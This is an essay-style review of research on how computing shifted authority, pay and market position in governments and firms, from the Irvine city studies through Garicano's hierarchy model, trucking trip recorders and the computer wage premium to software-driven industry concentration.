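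Shoshana Zuboff, writing in 1988 about paper mills and offices, described managers trying to prevent this kind of gain. Once a mill moved its controls onto computers, operators could see data about the whole process and could take over decisions that managers had made. Many managers were reluctant to let them, because their authority rested partly on knowing more than the operators. The technology made a shift of power possible, but the shift depended on the agreement of the managers who stood to lose power.

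### Personal computers

Kraemer and King argue that personal computers changed less than people expected. Many had expected them to change these contests by moving data and skill out of the central computing office. Governments used them mainly for word processing and other local jobs, or as terminals for the central computers that still did the important work. Energy Inc. also used its 500 personal computers essentially as terminals. The mainframe had always been a weak explanation for centralization because, as Kraemer and King point out, decentralized governments had often decentralized their mainframes too.

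Joey George, then a doctoral student at Irvine, found that among 224 city governments, those with more sophisticated computer systems had more decentralized decision-making. George thought lower managers were taking authority for themselves, whereas Klatzky had thought their superiors were delegating it. Decentralized cities may also simply have bought more sophisticated systems.

George and John King, Kraemer's longtime collaborator, returned to the question in 1991. According to the research summarized in Kraemer and Dedrick's *Computing and Public Organizations* (1997), computing does not by itself centralize or decentralize an organization. It can support either arrangement, and usually reinforces the trend already under way there.

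Officials still fought over where to put the computers. They usually argued about efficiency and service, but a survey of 1,846 computer users in 46 American cities found that they rated central and departmental computing services almost identically. The researchers suspected that the argument was really about power. *Centralized vs. decentralized computing* also identifies control as the central issue.

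Kraemer and Dedrick also describe a theory, from studies of cities over time, that separates who controls computing from who benefits. In three of its states, the group in control benefits. Computing serves the technical interests of technical managers, the operations of departments, or the broader aims of senior managers, depending on which group controls it. In a fourth, mixed state, the people in control are not consistently the ones whose interests computing serves. Including this state makes the theory less of a tautology, because one group can control computing while another benefits. Researchers also need to know how common the mixed state is, because if most organizations are in it, knowing who controls the computers would not help much in predicting who benefits.

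Kraemer and Dedrick were particularly troubled by Judith Innes's study of federal rules that made agencies collect data for environmental impact assessments and community development grants. Officials seldom used the data directly to make decisions, but citizens and other newcomers could cite it to draw attention to problems and dispute plans on terms the agencies had to accept. Kraemer and Dedrick wrote that this cast doubt on the earlier conclusions about existing elites, and that nobody yet understood how networked personal computers and email affected organizational politics. The newcomers gained because a law required agencies to produce the data, so the agencies did not fully control the effects of their own information systems.

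### The web and e-government

The web revived the hope that computers would reform government. The political scientist Jane Fountain began studying American federal agencies expecting the internet to overwhelm existing organizations and change them quickly. Kraemer and King report her conclusion that even the most innovative systems usually worked at the surface of what agencies did, and that people accepted them because they "leave the deep structure of political relationships intact". On this account, agencies adopt the uses of the web that threaten nobody important. Kraemer and King count her conclusion as support for their own view, though they also quote Fountain calling technology a catalyst for change at every level from the individual to the institution.

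Agre expected more change than this, but did not think anyone could predict its direction from the technology alone. His example is American elections. Better opinion research lets both parties aim precisely at the voters in the middle, which should make elections closer. But the parties also draw district boundaries, and the same research helps them create safe districts that protect incumbents. In congressional elections this second effect was stronger, and by 2002 only a small proportion of seats were seriously competitive.

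Agre's amplification model and the reinforcement thesis both fit the result in this case, but the amplification model also explains how it could have been different. If independent commissions had drawn the districts, the same technology might have made more seats competitive. The model's weakness is that it can fit almost any outcome afterwards, because an institution always contains forces pushing in several directions. Agre admits that people use the internet in too many ways for anyone to add up the effects. To test the model, researchers would have to name the forces and judge their strength before the technology arrived.

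Kraemer and King gave a firmer verdict in a 2003 paper that a journal published in 2006. They used about thirty-five years of American research to test four propositions held by people who expected computers to reform government.

Kraemer and King found limited support for the proposition that computers can reform public administration and its relations with the outside world. Computers had helped only with reforms that people already expected, such as centralized accounting. Kraemer and King also found that computers had changed the structure of organizations little and reinforced it a good deal. They cited the middle manager studies as evidence that senior leaders care about power, even if the technology itself is neutral.

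Reformers also believed that computers, properly used, would benefit administrators, staff and citizens alike. Kraemer and King replied that most of the benefits had gone to the functions that each government's dominant coalition favored. In the last proposition, reformers blamed managers for failing to understand what computers could do. Kraemer and King thought that managers understood this perfectly well where their own interests were concerned, and that the reformers' basic mistake was to assume that the people at the top wanted their organizations to change.

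Kraemer and King are less convincing on cases that seem to favor citizens. Santa Monica, California, built a public network that let residents write to city hall and hold discussions with each other from home or public terminals. Kraemer and King accept that the network largely achieved its aims, but they classify it as reinforcement because the city was already liberal and favored citizen participation. By this reasoning, a system that gives citizens more influence supports the thesis as long as the city wanted them to have it. The city's politics may explain why it built the network, but they don't show whether officials lost any influence to residents. Kraemer and King also cite a study of four Swedish municipalities, which is better evidence. It found that online democracy projects gave citizens more direct communication with politicians but little influence, because the politicians still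 set the agenda.

Kraemer and King raise the objection that most of their evidence predates the internet. They reply that the older studies carefully traced what happened when governments applied computers to particular tasks, and so did not depend on any one kind of machine. They add that later work, such as Fountain's, had confirmed the results.

The reply has some merit, since city managers probably had much the same motives in 2003 as in 1976. But it assumes that the type of machine makes little difference, which is the point in dispute. A study of mainframes cannot show what happens when citizens can search public records from home, or when junior staff can write to the whole organization at once. Kraemer and King also had little later work to rely on. They note in a footnote that systematic research on computers' effects in government was almost absent after the 1980s, because scholars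 had turned to managing and promoting the technology. Kraemer and Dedrick complained about this in 1997, and found that some of the newer articles only restated the old research.

There was also little electronic government to study. In a 2000 survey that Kraemer and King cite, about four-fifths of American cities and counties had websites, but only about 2 percent let people pay taxes, bills or parking tickets online. If the web had not yet changed who held power in city hall, this could have been because officials controlled it or because they had hardly begun to use it. Yet Kraemer and King wrote that they believed "even more strongly than before" that computers do not bring about reform. Only six years earlier, Kraemer and Dedrick had called the effects of the newer technologies poorly understood.

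Kraemer and King accepted that computers had helped to transform some industries, but noted that newcomers such as Dell and Amazon had led the change. They thought political institutions protect governments from that kind of competition. If so, incumbents keep their power partly because they are hard to replace, and not only because they control the computers.

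## Who gained inside firms: authority and pay, 1990s to 2022

From the 1990s on, much of the evidence comes from economists who studied companies. They had data on hundreds of factories and tens of thousands of trucks and workers, while the Irvine researchers had data on 42 cities. The economists asked who makes which decisions in a firm and who gets the money when a new technology makes the firm more productive, but they seldom asked who had chosen the technology.

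Who gained authority and who gained pay are separate questions. A factory worker who starts to set the pace of the work gains authority, but the owners may keep all the resulting profit.

### Knowing the answer or asking for it

In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano published a model in which firms have hierarchies so that not everyone has to learn everything. Workers learn to solve common problems and pass rare ones to a manager. For each kind of problem, the firm can pay for the worker to learn the answer (an information cost) or for the manager's time when the worker asks (a communication cost).

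Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2014), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, simplified the model and tested it. They thought economists were wrong to treat information technology and communication technology as one thing. A century ago, an ambassador could decide matters of war and peace because it was so hard to consult the government at home. Easier communication has since reduced the job largely to following instructions, while easier access to information now lets nurses diagnose many complaints that once needed a doctor.

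In the simplified model, every worker faces the same mix of problems, ranked from the most common to the rarest on a scale from 0 to 1. A worker learns the problems from 0 up to some point z. F(z) is the share of the problems arising in a day's work that fall within that range. Since the common problems come first, a worker who has learned half the list can handle more than half of the day's problems. A worker's output is worth 1 once someone has solved all of them, so the firm's profit per worker is

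1 − (a_p z + w_p) − h(1 − F(z))(a_m + w_m)

The first bracket is the cost of the worker, which is the wage w_p plus the cost of learning the list up to z. Learning the whole list costs a_p, so learning up to z costs a_p z. The last term is the cost of help. The worker has to ask a manager about a share 1 − F(z) of the problems, and each question takes h of the manager's time. A manager costs the wage w_m plus a_m, the cost of learning the whole list.

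The firm chooses the z that gives the highest profit. Teaching the worker slightly more costs a_p per unit of the list. It saves h f(z)(a_m + w_m), where f(z) is how often the next problem on the list comes up. The firm should keep teaching until the two are equal:

a_p = h f(z)(a_m + w_m)

Problems further down the list are rarer, so f(z) falls as z rises. If learning gets easier, it becomes worth teaching workers to solve some rarer problems, so z rises and workers make more of the decisions. If asking the manager gets easier, some of those rarer problems are no longer worth learning, so z falls and the manager makes more of the decisions. The same reasoning applies one level higher, where a plant manager can either learn to solve a problem or ask head office.

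The model also predicts the span of control, the number of people who report to one manager. Each worker uses h(1 − F(z)) of a manager's time, so one manager can support 1/[h(1 − F(z))] workers. Easier access to information widens the span because workers ask fewer questions. Easier communication could widen or narrow it, because workers ask more questions but each question takes less time.

Suppose, for example, that F(z) = 2z − z² and a manager costs 1 in total. Then f(z) = 2 − 2z, and the firm's best choice is z = 1 − a_p/(2h).

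| | z | Problems workers solve | Workers per manager | Cost of learning and help, per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start: h = 0.5, a_p = 0.4** | 0.6 | 84% | 12.5 | 0.32 |
| **Learning cost halved: a_p = 0.2** | 0.8 | 96% | 50 | 0.18 |
| **Communication cost halved: h = 0.25** | 0.2 | 36% | 6.25 | 0.24 |

A firm with 100 workers starts with eight managers. It needs only two if learning takes half as much effort, but sixteen if asking takes half as much. The studies of middle managers may also have disagreed for thirty years because some organizations bought mostly technology that made learning easier, while others bought mostly technology that made asking easier.

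The firm's costs fall in both cases. Wages are fixed in the model, so the whole saving becomes profit, even when workers take over nearly all the decisions. Fixed wages are a simplification, but the example shows how workers can gain much more authority without earning more.

The model assumes that the firm puts each decision wherever it is most profitable. It leaves out office politics, such as Markus's divisional accountants hiding figures from head office. This makes it a rival to the reinforcement thesis, because in the model the direction of the change depends on the kind of technology, not on who controls it. Economists have since added AI to the model in papers such as *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) and *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025).

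### Planning and design software against networks

To test the model, Bloom and colleagues needed technologies that each mainly reduced one of the two costs. For information, they used two kinds of software. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) puts a company's orders, stocks, production and finances into one system that a plant manager can consult directly. Computer-aided design and manufacturing (CAD/CAM) helps production workers design parts and program machines themselves. For communication, they used intranets, the private networks that connect a company's sites.

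In the summer of 2006, 51 interviewers telephoned plant managers at manufacturers with 50 to 5,000 employees. They asked how much a plant manager could invest without permission from head office, and who decided on hiring, new products and sales. They also asked whether workers or managers set the pace of work and divided up the tasks, and how many people reported directly to the plant manager. The researchers matched about 950 of these firms, in the United States and seven European countries, with a marketing company's records of their software and networks.

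These questions were better than the ones the Irvine project had sent to chief executives in 1975, because they were about particular decisions and did not mention computers. The interviewers did not know how well each firm was doing, and the managers did not know their answers were being scored, but the plant manager was still the only source.

Plant managers had more authority in firms with ERP and less in firms with intranets. Each difference was about 0.19 of a standard deviation between a firm that had the technology throughout and one that had none. CAD/CAM was associated with a span of control about 28 percent wider. It was also associated with a 10-percentage-point higher chance that workers set both their pace and their tasks, which they did in only 8 percent of firms. Both CAD/CAM results rest on very few firms, because only about 3 percent of the sample used it. Workers seemed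 to have less authority in firms with intranets, but this estimate was too imprecise to rely on.

Few firms go from having none of a technology to having it everywhere, so Bloom and colleagues also calculated the effect of a 60 percent rise in adoption, which is about the gap in computing equipment between Europe and the United States. A rise of that size in ERP would increase plant managers' authority by 0.038 of a standard deviation, while the same rise in intranets would reduce it by 0.040. They call the ERP effect substantial because it equals the effect of raising the share of employees with degrees by 38 percent. But it is a small change in managers' authority, and in a firm that expanded both technologies at this rate, the two effects would nearly cancel out.

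This may be why many earlier studies found no consistent effect. Researchers often just counted computers, which make it easier both to look things up and to ask someone else. In this sample, too, the number of computers per employee had no clear relation to plant managers' authority.

The opposite effects of the two technologies are good evidence for the model, because the main alternatives predict that both would move decisions in the same direction. Both should have moved decisions down if computers mattered mostly because they let plants coordinate without head office, or up if they mattered mostly because head office could see more.

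But the firms may have bought technology to suit the organization they already had. A company that trusts its plant managers may buy them planning software, roughly as the reinforcement thesis would predict. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked for reasons to adopt that were unrelated to how a firm was organized. For ERP, they used distance from Walldorf, the German town where the market leader, SAP, is based, because closer firms were more likely to adopt. For intranets, they used the price of leased lines, which varied between countries because of differences in telecommunications regulation and mattered most in industries that relied heavily on networks.

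The signs stayed the same, but the estimates became about ten times as large or more. ERP now appeared to raise plant managers' authority by almost 1.9 standard deviations, based on only 161 firms. The estimate for intranets was −2.8, significant only at the 10 percent level. Bloom and colleagues suggest that errors in measuring the technology had made the first estimates too small, but concede that their instruments were weaker than they would have liked. These results help establish the direction of the effects but are weak evidence of their size.

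The interviews were also limited because they covered who makes decisions but not who monitors them. ERP gives head office the same live figures as the plant. At Golden Triangle, a shared database had strengthened headquarters by giving it this kind of access. A separate survey of IT managers at medium-sized German and Polish firms found no significant difference in how well ERP informed middle and top managers. Head office may let a plant manager hire without permission because it will see the effect on costs within days. The manager then makes more decisions but is also easier to hold to account. Bloom and colleagues checked one version of this idea by adjusting for plant managers' bonuses, and their results hardly changed, but they call the test crude.

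### Trip recorders in American trucking

Trucking companies used computers to collect information about their drivers. In *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, Baker and Hubbard (2004) studied owner-operators, drivers who own their trucks. Owner-operators have a good reason to look after the engine, and they can refuse a load (the industry calls this "no forced dispatch"). Company drivers can refuse only by quitting, and may then have to find their own way home.

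Trucking firms disliked these refusals, which made it harder to plan return trips. But they had no good way to check how employees treated company trucks. A driver could speed, take a long break and still arrive on time, but the speeding wore down the engine. In the late 1980s, firms began to install on-board computers. The simplest kind, the trip recorder, cost about $500 and logged speed, acceleration and fuel use for the company to read when the truck came back. A firm could now get careful driving from an employee and no longer needed the driver to own the truck.

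Baker and Hubbard compared government surveys of about 19,000 tractor-trailers in 1987 and 35,000 in 1992. The share driven by their owners fell from 14.6 to 10.1 percent, while the share with on-board computers rose from almost none to about a fifth. They sorted the trucks into narrow groups, such as long hauls of food in refrigerated vans based in California, and found that the owner-operated share fell most in the groups where computer adoption was highest. Baker and Hubbard attribute between a quarter and a half of the total decline to the computers.

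Firms did not install the computers at random, so some of this link could have another cause. But the fuel figures fit the explanation. On long hauls, trucks with trip recorders got an extra 0.29 miles per gallon with company drivers and 0.13 with owner-operators, as we would expect if owner-operators were already driving carefully. The difference between these gains was only weakly significant because so few owner-operators had recorders.

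Here, easier access to information took authority away from the people at the bottom, the opposite of what happened with ERP and CAD/CAM. A trip recorder shows the company what the worker did, whereas design software gives workers the information they need for their own decisions. Garicano's model covers only information that helps workers decide, because everyone in it already works in the firm's interest and nobody needs watching.

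*Make versus Buy in Trucking* (Baker and Hubbard, 2003) examined how onboard computers affected whether shippers, the firms with goods to move, used their own trucks or hired carriers that serve many customers. Trip recorders shifted hauls toward shippers' own fleets by making drivers easier to supervise. Supervision is hard in these fleets because drivers often unload and sort goods as well as drive. More advanced computers also showed dispatchers where a truck was and let them message the driver. These features shifted hauls toward carriers, whose dispatchers had stronger reasons to find a load for the return trip.

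The effects were modest. Where 20 percent more of the trucks had trip recorders, the shippers' share of hauls rose by about 2 percentage points more. Replacing that many recorders with the advanced systems raised the carriers' share by about 3 points. The computer's features therefore affected whether shippers or carriers gained, but both could now monitor the driver.

### Computers, pencils and pay

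None of these studies shows what happened to earnings. *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (Krueger, 1993), the best-known early attempt to find out, used large American household surveys from 1984 and 1989. In 1989, people who used a computer at work earned 38 percent more per hour than people who did not. Much of the gap reflected differences in education and type of job, and after adjusting for such differences, Krueger put the premium at 10 to 15 percent. Graduates were much more likely to use computers, so the spread of computers could explain a third to a half of the rise in the payoff to education in the 1980s.

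The premium was about 20 percent for nonunion workers but only 8 percent for union members. Krueger took this as evidence that employers were paying for skill. Unions tend to narrow the pay gaps between more and less skilled workers, which would explain the smaller premium. If workers had instead been bargaining for a share of the profits from computers, union members should have had the larger premium.

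Another of Krueger's results suggests a different explanation. Of all computer uses, email was associated with the highest pay. Krueger attributed this to its frequent use by senior executives, who were highly paid for other reasons.

DiNardo and Pischke (1997) tested this doubt in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited* by applying the same method to other things people use at work. They found a very similar computer premium in three German surveys, but workers who used calculators, telephones, pens or pencils also earned a good deal more, as did those who sat down at work. Hardly anyone believes that giving workers pencils would raise their wages. Better-paid jobs tend to involve pencils, and the computer premium may likewise reflect the kinds of jobs that involved computers.

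This shows that Krueger's method cannot separate the effect of the computer from the effect of having a good job, though it doesn't prove that computers had no effect on pay. According to *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited* (Spitz-Oener, 2007), research on the computer premium effectively stopped after the pencil result. *Computers and the Wage Structure*, a Levy Institute paper, raises two more objections. Krueger's premium implies that being able to use a computer is worth two years of schooling, which seems too much. And most of the growth in American wage inequality after 1979 came in the early 1980s, when no more than about a quarter of workers used a computer.

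If the pencil explanation is right, employers gave computers first to people who already had better jobs. That fits the reinforcement thesis's claim about who gets the technology, but it removes the evidence that the technology benefited them.

In *Computing Inequality*, Autor, Katz and Krueger (1998) compared industries rather than individual employees. They found that demand for college graduates had grown strongly since 1940, mostly because individual industries were employing more of them, particularly after 1970. According to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, the industries that used computers most seem to have reorganized work in ways that favored educated employees. This suggests that computers helped people who were already ahead, but the cause could also run the other way, because an industry that hires more graduates will probably buy them more computers.

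### Automation and the division of the gains

In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) focused on the workers who lost from automation, which they define as machines or software taking over tasks people used to do. They grouped American workers by characteristics such as age, sex and education, and estimated how much each group had specialized in routine tasks in industries that automated quickly. The groups that lost the most tasks between 1980 and 2016 also fell furthest behind in pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the American wage structure to these relative losses. In their model, automation can cause large losses for some workers even when it raises firms' productivity only slightly.

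At first, this seems inconsistent with the factories where software gave workers more authority. Bloom and colleagues reasoned that automation should reduce workers' authority, because a machine that takes over the most common tasks leaves workers with fewer tasks and managers with as many as before. They found the opposite, but they could ask only about workers the factories still employed. If a machine replaces half the workers and the rest use CAD/CAM to plan their own work, a survey of that factory will show a gain in authority and will miss the replaced workers, who are counted in the wage figures.

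Firms can also decide how to share a gain among the people who stay. *Who Profits from Patents?* (Kline, Petkova and colleagues, 2019) used American tax records to compare firms whose patent applications the patent office initially allowed with firms whose applications it initially rejected. Valuable patents made firms more productive and raised pay. On average, workers received about 30 cents of each extra dollar. Those who had been at the firm since the year of the application received about twice that share, while the starting pay of new employees did not change. The gains went mostly to men and to workers in the top half of the earnings distribution.

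Kline and colleagues think the firms paid these employees more because they were the most costly to replace. Barley's hospital technologists gained control of their scanner for a similar reason. The study is good evidence about how firms divide a windfall, but only indirect evidence about computing, because it looks at patents, which give a firm a temporary monopoly that most software does not.

### Contradiction or limit?

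Production workers are the group most likely to have gained authority while losing relative pay. Those with design software had more say over their work, during a period when automation was lowering the relative pay of people who did routine tasks. But this conclusion combines separate studies of different workers. Bloom and colleagues expected changes in authority to affect wage inequality too, but they tested only how technology affected authority.

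The results on ERP and intranets contradict a strong version of the reinforcement thesis, in which technology is neutral and its effects depend entirely on who controls it. The two technologies were associated with opposite changes in the same sample of firms, and the researchers could predict the direction of each change without knowing who had chosen the systems. Kraemer and Dedrick concluded that computing by itself neither centralizes nor decentralizes, which may be true of computers in general but not of particular kinds of software.

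A weaker version of the claim, that the people who control computing usually gain, holds up better. Head office probably chose most of the company-wide systems, and it could take back any decision it had delegated. In Garicano's model, the firm lets a plant manager decide only as long as this is more profitable, so the manager's authority is real but conditional, and the owners gain either way. To test the weaker version, researchers would need to record who chose each system and whether plant managers kept their new authority when head office wanted it back. Bloom and colleagues had a single round of interviews and did not ask who had chosen the software.

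Trucking shows that control of computing decisions protects people only from others in their organization, not from competitors who use the technology better. Owner-operators decided which computers went into their own cabs, and few wanted any. Even among trucks that usually worked more than 500 miles from base, only about 10 percent of those driven by their owners had an on-board computer in 1992, against 35 percent of those with company drivers. Owner-operators still lost ground, because the computers in other people's trucks made company drivers a better alternative.

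## Which firms gained: market concentration and newcomers, 1980s to 2024

Large firms can lose to competitors that make better use of computers, just as the owner-operators did. Every firm decides what its own computers do, so we cannot use control of computing decisions to predict which of two competitors will win. Economists have instead asked whether firms that were already large gained the most from software.

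Most of this research measures the share of an industry's sales that goes to its largest firms. This share shows concentration, but finding entrenchment requires following the same firms over time, which fewer studies have done.

### Why software favors large firms

Software costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy. Suppose a program would cost a retailer $10 million to develop and save 50 cents on every order. A retailer with 100 million orders would save $50 million, so it develops the program. One with 10 million orders would save only $5 million, so it doesn't, and its cost per order stays higher. The larger retailer can then cut its prices and win more orders, which makes its next program worth even more.

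Software also lets a large firm copy a better way of working across all its sites. *Scale without Mass* (Brynjolfsson, McAfee and colleagues, 2007) describes how the pharmacy chain CVS found in 2002 that 17 percent of prescriptions ran into trouble at the insurance check, usually after the customer had left. CVS moved the check to the moment when the customer handed in the prescription, and built the change into its pharmacies' shared system. Within a year, more than 4,000 pharmacies were working the new way, whereas an independent pharmacist with the same idea would have improved only one shop.

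A smaller rival can often buy similar software, but at least 80 percent of the cost of a company-wide system goes into the firm's own business practices and training, according to an estimate that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite. Competitors cannot buy those and find them hard to imitate.

Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard (2024) argue in *Information Technology and Returns to Scale* that size matters for a different reason: large firms have more tasks to coordinate, so technology that makes coordination easier is worth more to them. Using detailed data on French firms, they find that as a firm grows, its demand for information technology grows faster than its demand for other inputs. A fall in the price of computing therefore helps large firms more than small ones.

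De Ridder argues in *Market Power and Innovation in the Intangible Economy* that software raises a firm's fixed costs and lowers the cost of each extra unit it sells. Firms that use a lot of software can therefore undercut other firms, which discourages newcomers from entering the market. De Ridder estimated a model of this on French and American data. In the model, productivity rises at first, then grows more slowly than it did before the rise.

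### Software and rising concentration

Bessen (2020), in *Industry Concentration and Information Technology*, studied the proprietary software that firms develop for their own use and do not share with competitors. American firms were investing about $250 billion a year in it. Firms in a concentrating industry may have more money to spend on software, so Bessen used instrumental variables, as Bloom and colleagues had done for planning software and intranets. The estimates still showed a strong link between proprietary software and industry concentration, and the software accounted for most of the rise in concentration. The top four firms in each industry benefited disproportionately.

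*Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*, by Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion by comparing American firms. Information technology raised firms' sales more than their employment, and it helped larger firms more because they could repeat an efficient routine across many sites and markets. The researchers' summary for ProMarket uses retail as an example of the rising concentration they wanted to explain. The top four firms' share of the average retail industry rose from 30 percent in the 1990s to more than 40 percent in the 2010s.

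Lashkari and colleagues concluded that cheaper information technology could explain much of the change in concentration in France. An earlier version of the paper, *Information Technology & Returns to Scale* (2020), estimated that it explained about half of the trends studied. Studies of two countries agree on the direction of the effect. The exact shares are less certain because each depends on a statistical model of what would have happened if computing had stayed expensive.

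Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, asked what concentration does to workers. They used the American Economic Census from 1982 to 2012 to compare 676 industries covering about 80 percent of employment. On average, the largest firms' share of sales rose in all six broad sectors they studied. It rose fastest in retail, where the top four firms gained about 2.3 percentage points every five years.

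Their argument starts from the share of a firm's income that goes to its workers, which in a simple model is

labor share = α / m

Here α measures how much output depends on labor, and m is the markup, the firm's price divided by the cost of producing one more unit. If α is 0.7, a firm that sells at cost pays 70 percent of its income to workers, and a firm with a markup of 1.4 pays 50 percent. The most productive firms in an industry tend to have higher markups. Suppose a "superstar" firm with a markup of 1.4 grows from 20 to 60 percent of an industry in which all other firms sell at cost. The industry's labor share falls from 66 to 58 percent, although no firm has changed the share of its income that it pays to workers.

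The census data fit this account well. Labor's share fell most in the industries that concentrated most, mainly because business moved to firms with low labor shares rather than because the share fell at the average firm. Research confined to changes within firms, as most studies of authority and pay are, would have missed much of the loss. Autor and colleagues attribute about half of the fall in the labor share outside finance to rising concentration, in one calculation that they call highly speculative.

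These results are weaker evidence about software. The superstar model begins with tougher competition, as when customers can compare prices more easily and more of them choose the most productive firm. Autor and colleagues mention information technology as one of several other forces that could produce the same pattern. They also found that concentration rose more in industries where new patents were slower to attract citations, a sign that knowledge was spreading more slowly from the leaders to other firms. This would fit with leading firms keeping their best software to themselves, though patents measure that only indirectly.

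The rise in concentration also began long before computing, so software cannot have started it. In 2024, Spencer Kwon, Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann published a century of American data showing that the largest 1 percent of corporations held about 70 percent of corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97 percent by the 2010s. Concentration rose most in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and most in services, retail and wholesale afterwards. In each industry, it rose along with spending on research and information technology. Software may therefore have brought to shops and offices the kind of scale that heavy machinery had already brought to factories.

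ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank in Washington, objected that the usual national measures of concentration leave out imports and combine companies that serve separate markets. It added that studies of narrower, local markets have found falling concentration. If a national chain opens a store in a town that had only one grocer, national concentration rises even though shoppers in that town gain a choice. This is a good objection to the claim that shoppers have fewer options, but it matters less for the question of which firms gained, because the chain has still grown. Imports do not seem to explain the link between concentration and the labor share, since that link changed little when Autor and colleagues accounted for imports in manufacturing.

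Early evidence on AI is similar to the evidence on software. In 2024, Tania Babina and colleagues reported that American firms that hired more people with AI skills during the 2010s grew faster in sales, employment and market value. They measured this hiring from employees' résumés. To check that growth was not causing the hiring, they also compared firms whose usual recruiting universities produced different numbers of AI graduates. The growth came mostly from new products and was concentrated among firms that were already large. Industries that invested more in AI also became more concentrated. This was before generative AI came into wide use, when a company that wanted AI usually needed its own specialists and data, and large companies had more of both.

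### A new leader can raise concentration too

These concentration results don't show that the same firms stayed on top. Suppose two store chains compete in ten cities of equal size, and in each city the chain with lower costs gets all the customers. At first, every branch works in its own way, and chain A wins six cities while chain B wins four. Then one branch finds a much better process, and its chain uses software to copy it to the other branches. That chain now wins nine of the ten cities.

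The Herfindahl index, a common measure of concentration, adds up the squares of the firms' market shares. With two firms holding 60% and 40% of the market, it starts at 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.

| | Chain A's share | Chain B's share | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Period 1** | 60% | 40% | 0.52 |
| **Period 2, if A finds the better process** | 90% | 10% | 0.82 |
| **Period 2, if B finds it** | 10% | 90% | 0.82 |

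Concentration rises by the same amount whether A or B finds the process, but the incumbent becomes more entrenched if A finds it and loses most of its business if B does.

The example simplifies the model in *Scale without Mass*, in which two firms look for better processes in every period and their software determines how faithfully they can copy the best one to all their branches. When copying is poor, costs differ from branch to branch, and the leader's small built-in advantage usually keeps it ahead. When copying is perfect, the firm with the best process wins every city. Both firms are equally likely to find that process, so the leader has a 50% chance of losing its place each period. Better software therefore increases the leader's market share but makes its position less secure.

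The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that both firms are equally likely to find the best process. If the leader can pay for more programmers and experiments, it will find the best process more often, and the same software will help it stay ahead.

To test their model, Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed listed companies in 61 American industries from 1987 to 2004. They measured turbulence, the average number of places firms moved each year in their industry's sales ranking. After 1996, when company-wide software and the internet were spreading, firms moved about one more place per year than before. The increase was larger in industries that used more information technology, as the model predicts.

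Concentration also grew faster after 1996, but its connection with technology is less clear. Industries that used more technology concentrated faster than others only when Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave more weight to industries with more employees. They also say they cannot rule out that the changes in competition led firms to buy the technology.

### How newcomers overtook incumbents

Dell was a newcomer that used computing to overtake older firms. Personal computer makers used to build machines before they had orders for them, so they often had too much stock or too little. According to Kraemer and King, Dell organized its business around customers' orders, which let it replace much of its inventory with information. The internet suited this method well. Other makers copied Dell's method after it had taken part of their market. But Kraemer and King add that falling profits and intense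 competition had already weakened the industry's established firms.

Wal-Mart was much smaller than Kmart at the start of the 1980s. By the late 1990s it was the market leader, with a system that quickly sent sales and stock figures from every store to headquarters. Kmart often ran out of goods because it forecast demand badly. In October 2000, it announced a $1.7 billion program to rebuild its warehouses and computer systems, partly by adopting Wal-Mart's methods. A year later it wrote off $130 million of that work, and in January 2002 it declared bankruptcy. Kmart had controlled its own computing throughout and had plenty of money to spend on it, but it had gone through four heads of information technology in five years.

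Amazon also benefited from its store being software. When it found a better design for its checkout page, it could show the new page to every customer at once, while a traditional retailer had to change its shops one by one.

A 1990 study by Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark offers a reason for failures like Kmart's. They looked at companies that made equipment for printing circuits onto silicon chips, and found that the leading company repeatedly lost its position when a new generation of equipment arrived, even when the new machines used much the same components. They argued that a company builds its departments and habits around the way its current product fits together. When a rival puts familiar parts together differently, the company's engineers tend to recognize the parts but miss the new arrangement. If this also applies to retailing, Kmart could have bought every system Wal-Mart used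 and still have run its stores the old way.

Incumbents sometimes recover by combining a challenger's technology with something the challenger lacks. In January 1998, the broker Charles Schwab offered all its customers online trades for $29.95. By December, Schwab had a higher stock market value than Merrill Lynch, which managed nearly three times as much client money. Merrill started an online service in 1999 and combined it with advice from its large research staff. By October 2005, Merrill was worth almost four times as much as Schwab.

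These cases show that computing can help a newcomer beat an incumbent, but not how often it does. People write case studies about Dell and Amazon because those companies succeeded. Kraemer and King note that many other companies tried to transform an industry with the internet and disappeared when the dot-com boom ended.

### Leaders became harder to displace after 2000

In *Declining Industrial Dynamism*, Bessen, Denk and colleagues (2020) measured how often a firm in the top four of its industry by sales dropped out of the top four. This became more common for several decades after 1970, when Wal-Mart and Dell rose, and much less common after 2000. According to a summary by Kevin Michel, lower-ranked firms also jumped into the top four less often, and turnover among the 100 largest firms fell to levels last seen in the 1970s.

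Autor and colleagues found the same trend among the 500 American listed companies with the highest sales. In 2000, 66 percent of the companies in the top 500 had also been there five years earlier. In 2015, the share was 82 percent.

Bessen and colleagues looked for a change that coincided with the decline in displacement of leading firms. They found that leading firms' investment in software rose sharply around 2000, and that firms that invested more were less likely to lose their positions. Mergers and lobbying did not fit the timing, because the gap between the leading firms and the next tier had not widened on either. In a later summary, *Declining Industrial Disruption* (2021), they attribute most of the decline in displacement to investments of this kind and say the relationship appears to be causal. They also found that leaders with higher markups were more likely to lose their positions,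 which counts against the idea that leaders were safe simply because they faced little price competition.

This does not necessarily contradict the turbulence that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found up to 2004. The decline that Bessen and colleagues found began only around 2000, so the two findings overlap by just a few years. The studies also measure different things. Turbulence counts movement anywhere in an industry's ranking, and the firms in twentieth and thirtieth place can trade positions every year while the top four stay the same.

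The timing suggests that computing first helped challengers and later helped the firms that had won. Bessen and colleagues cite Wal-Mart and Amazon as leaders that invest heavily in their own systems, and both had risen by using computers to overtake older retailers. This pattern is hard to call reinforcement, at least in the earlier period, because many of the incumbents of 1980 were not the firms that gained. The leaders of 2015 could lose their position too, either to a technology that works differently from the one they have mastered or to antitrust action of the kind the American government once took against IBM.
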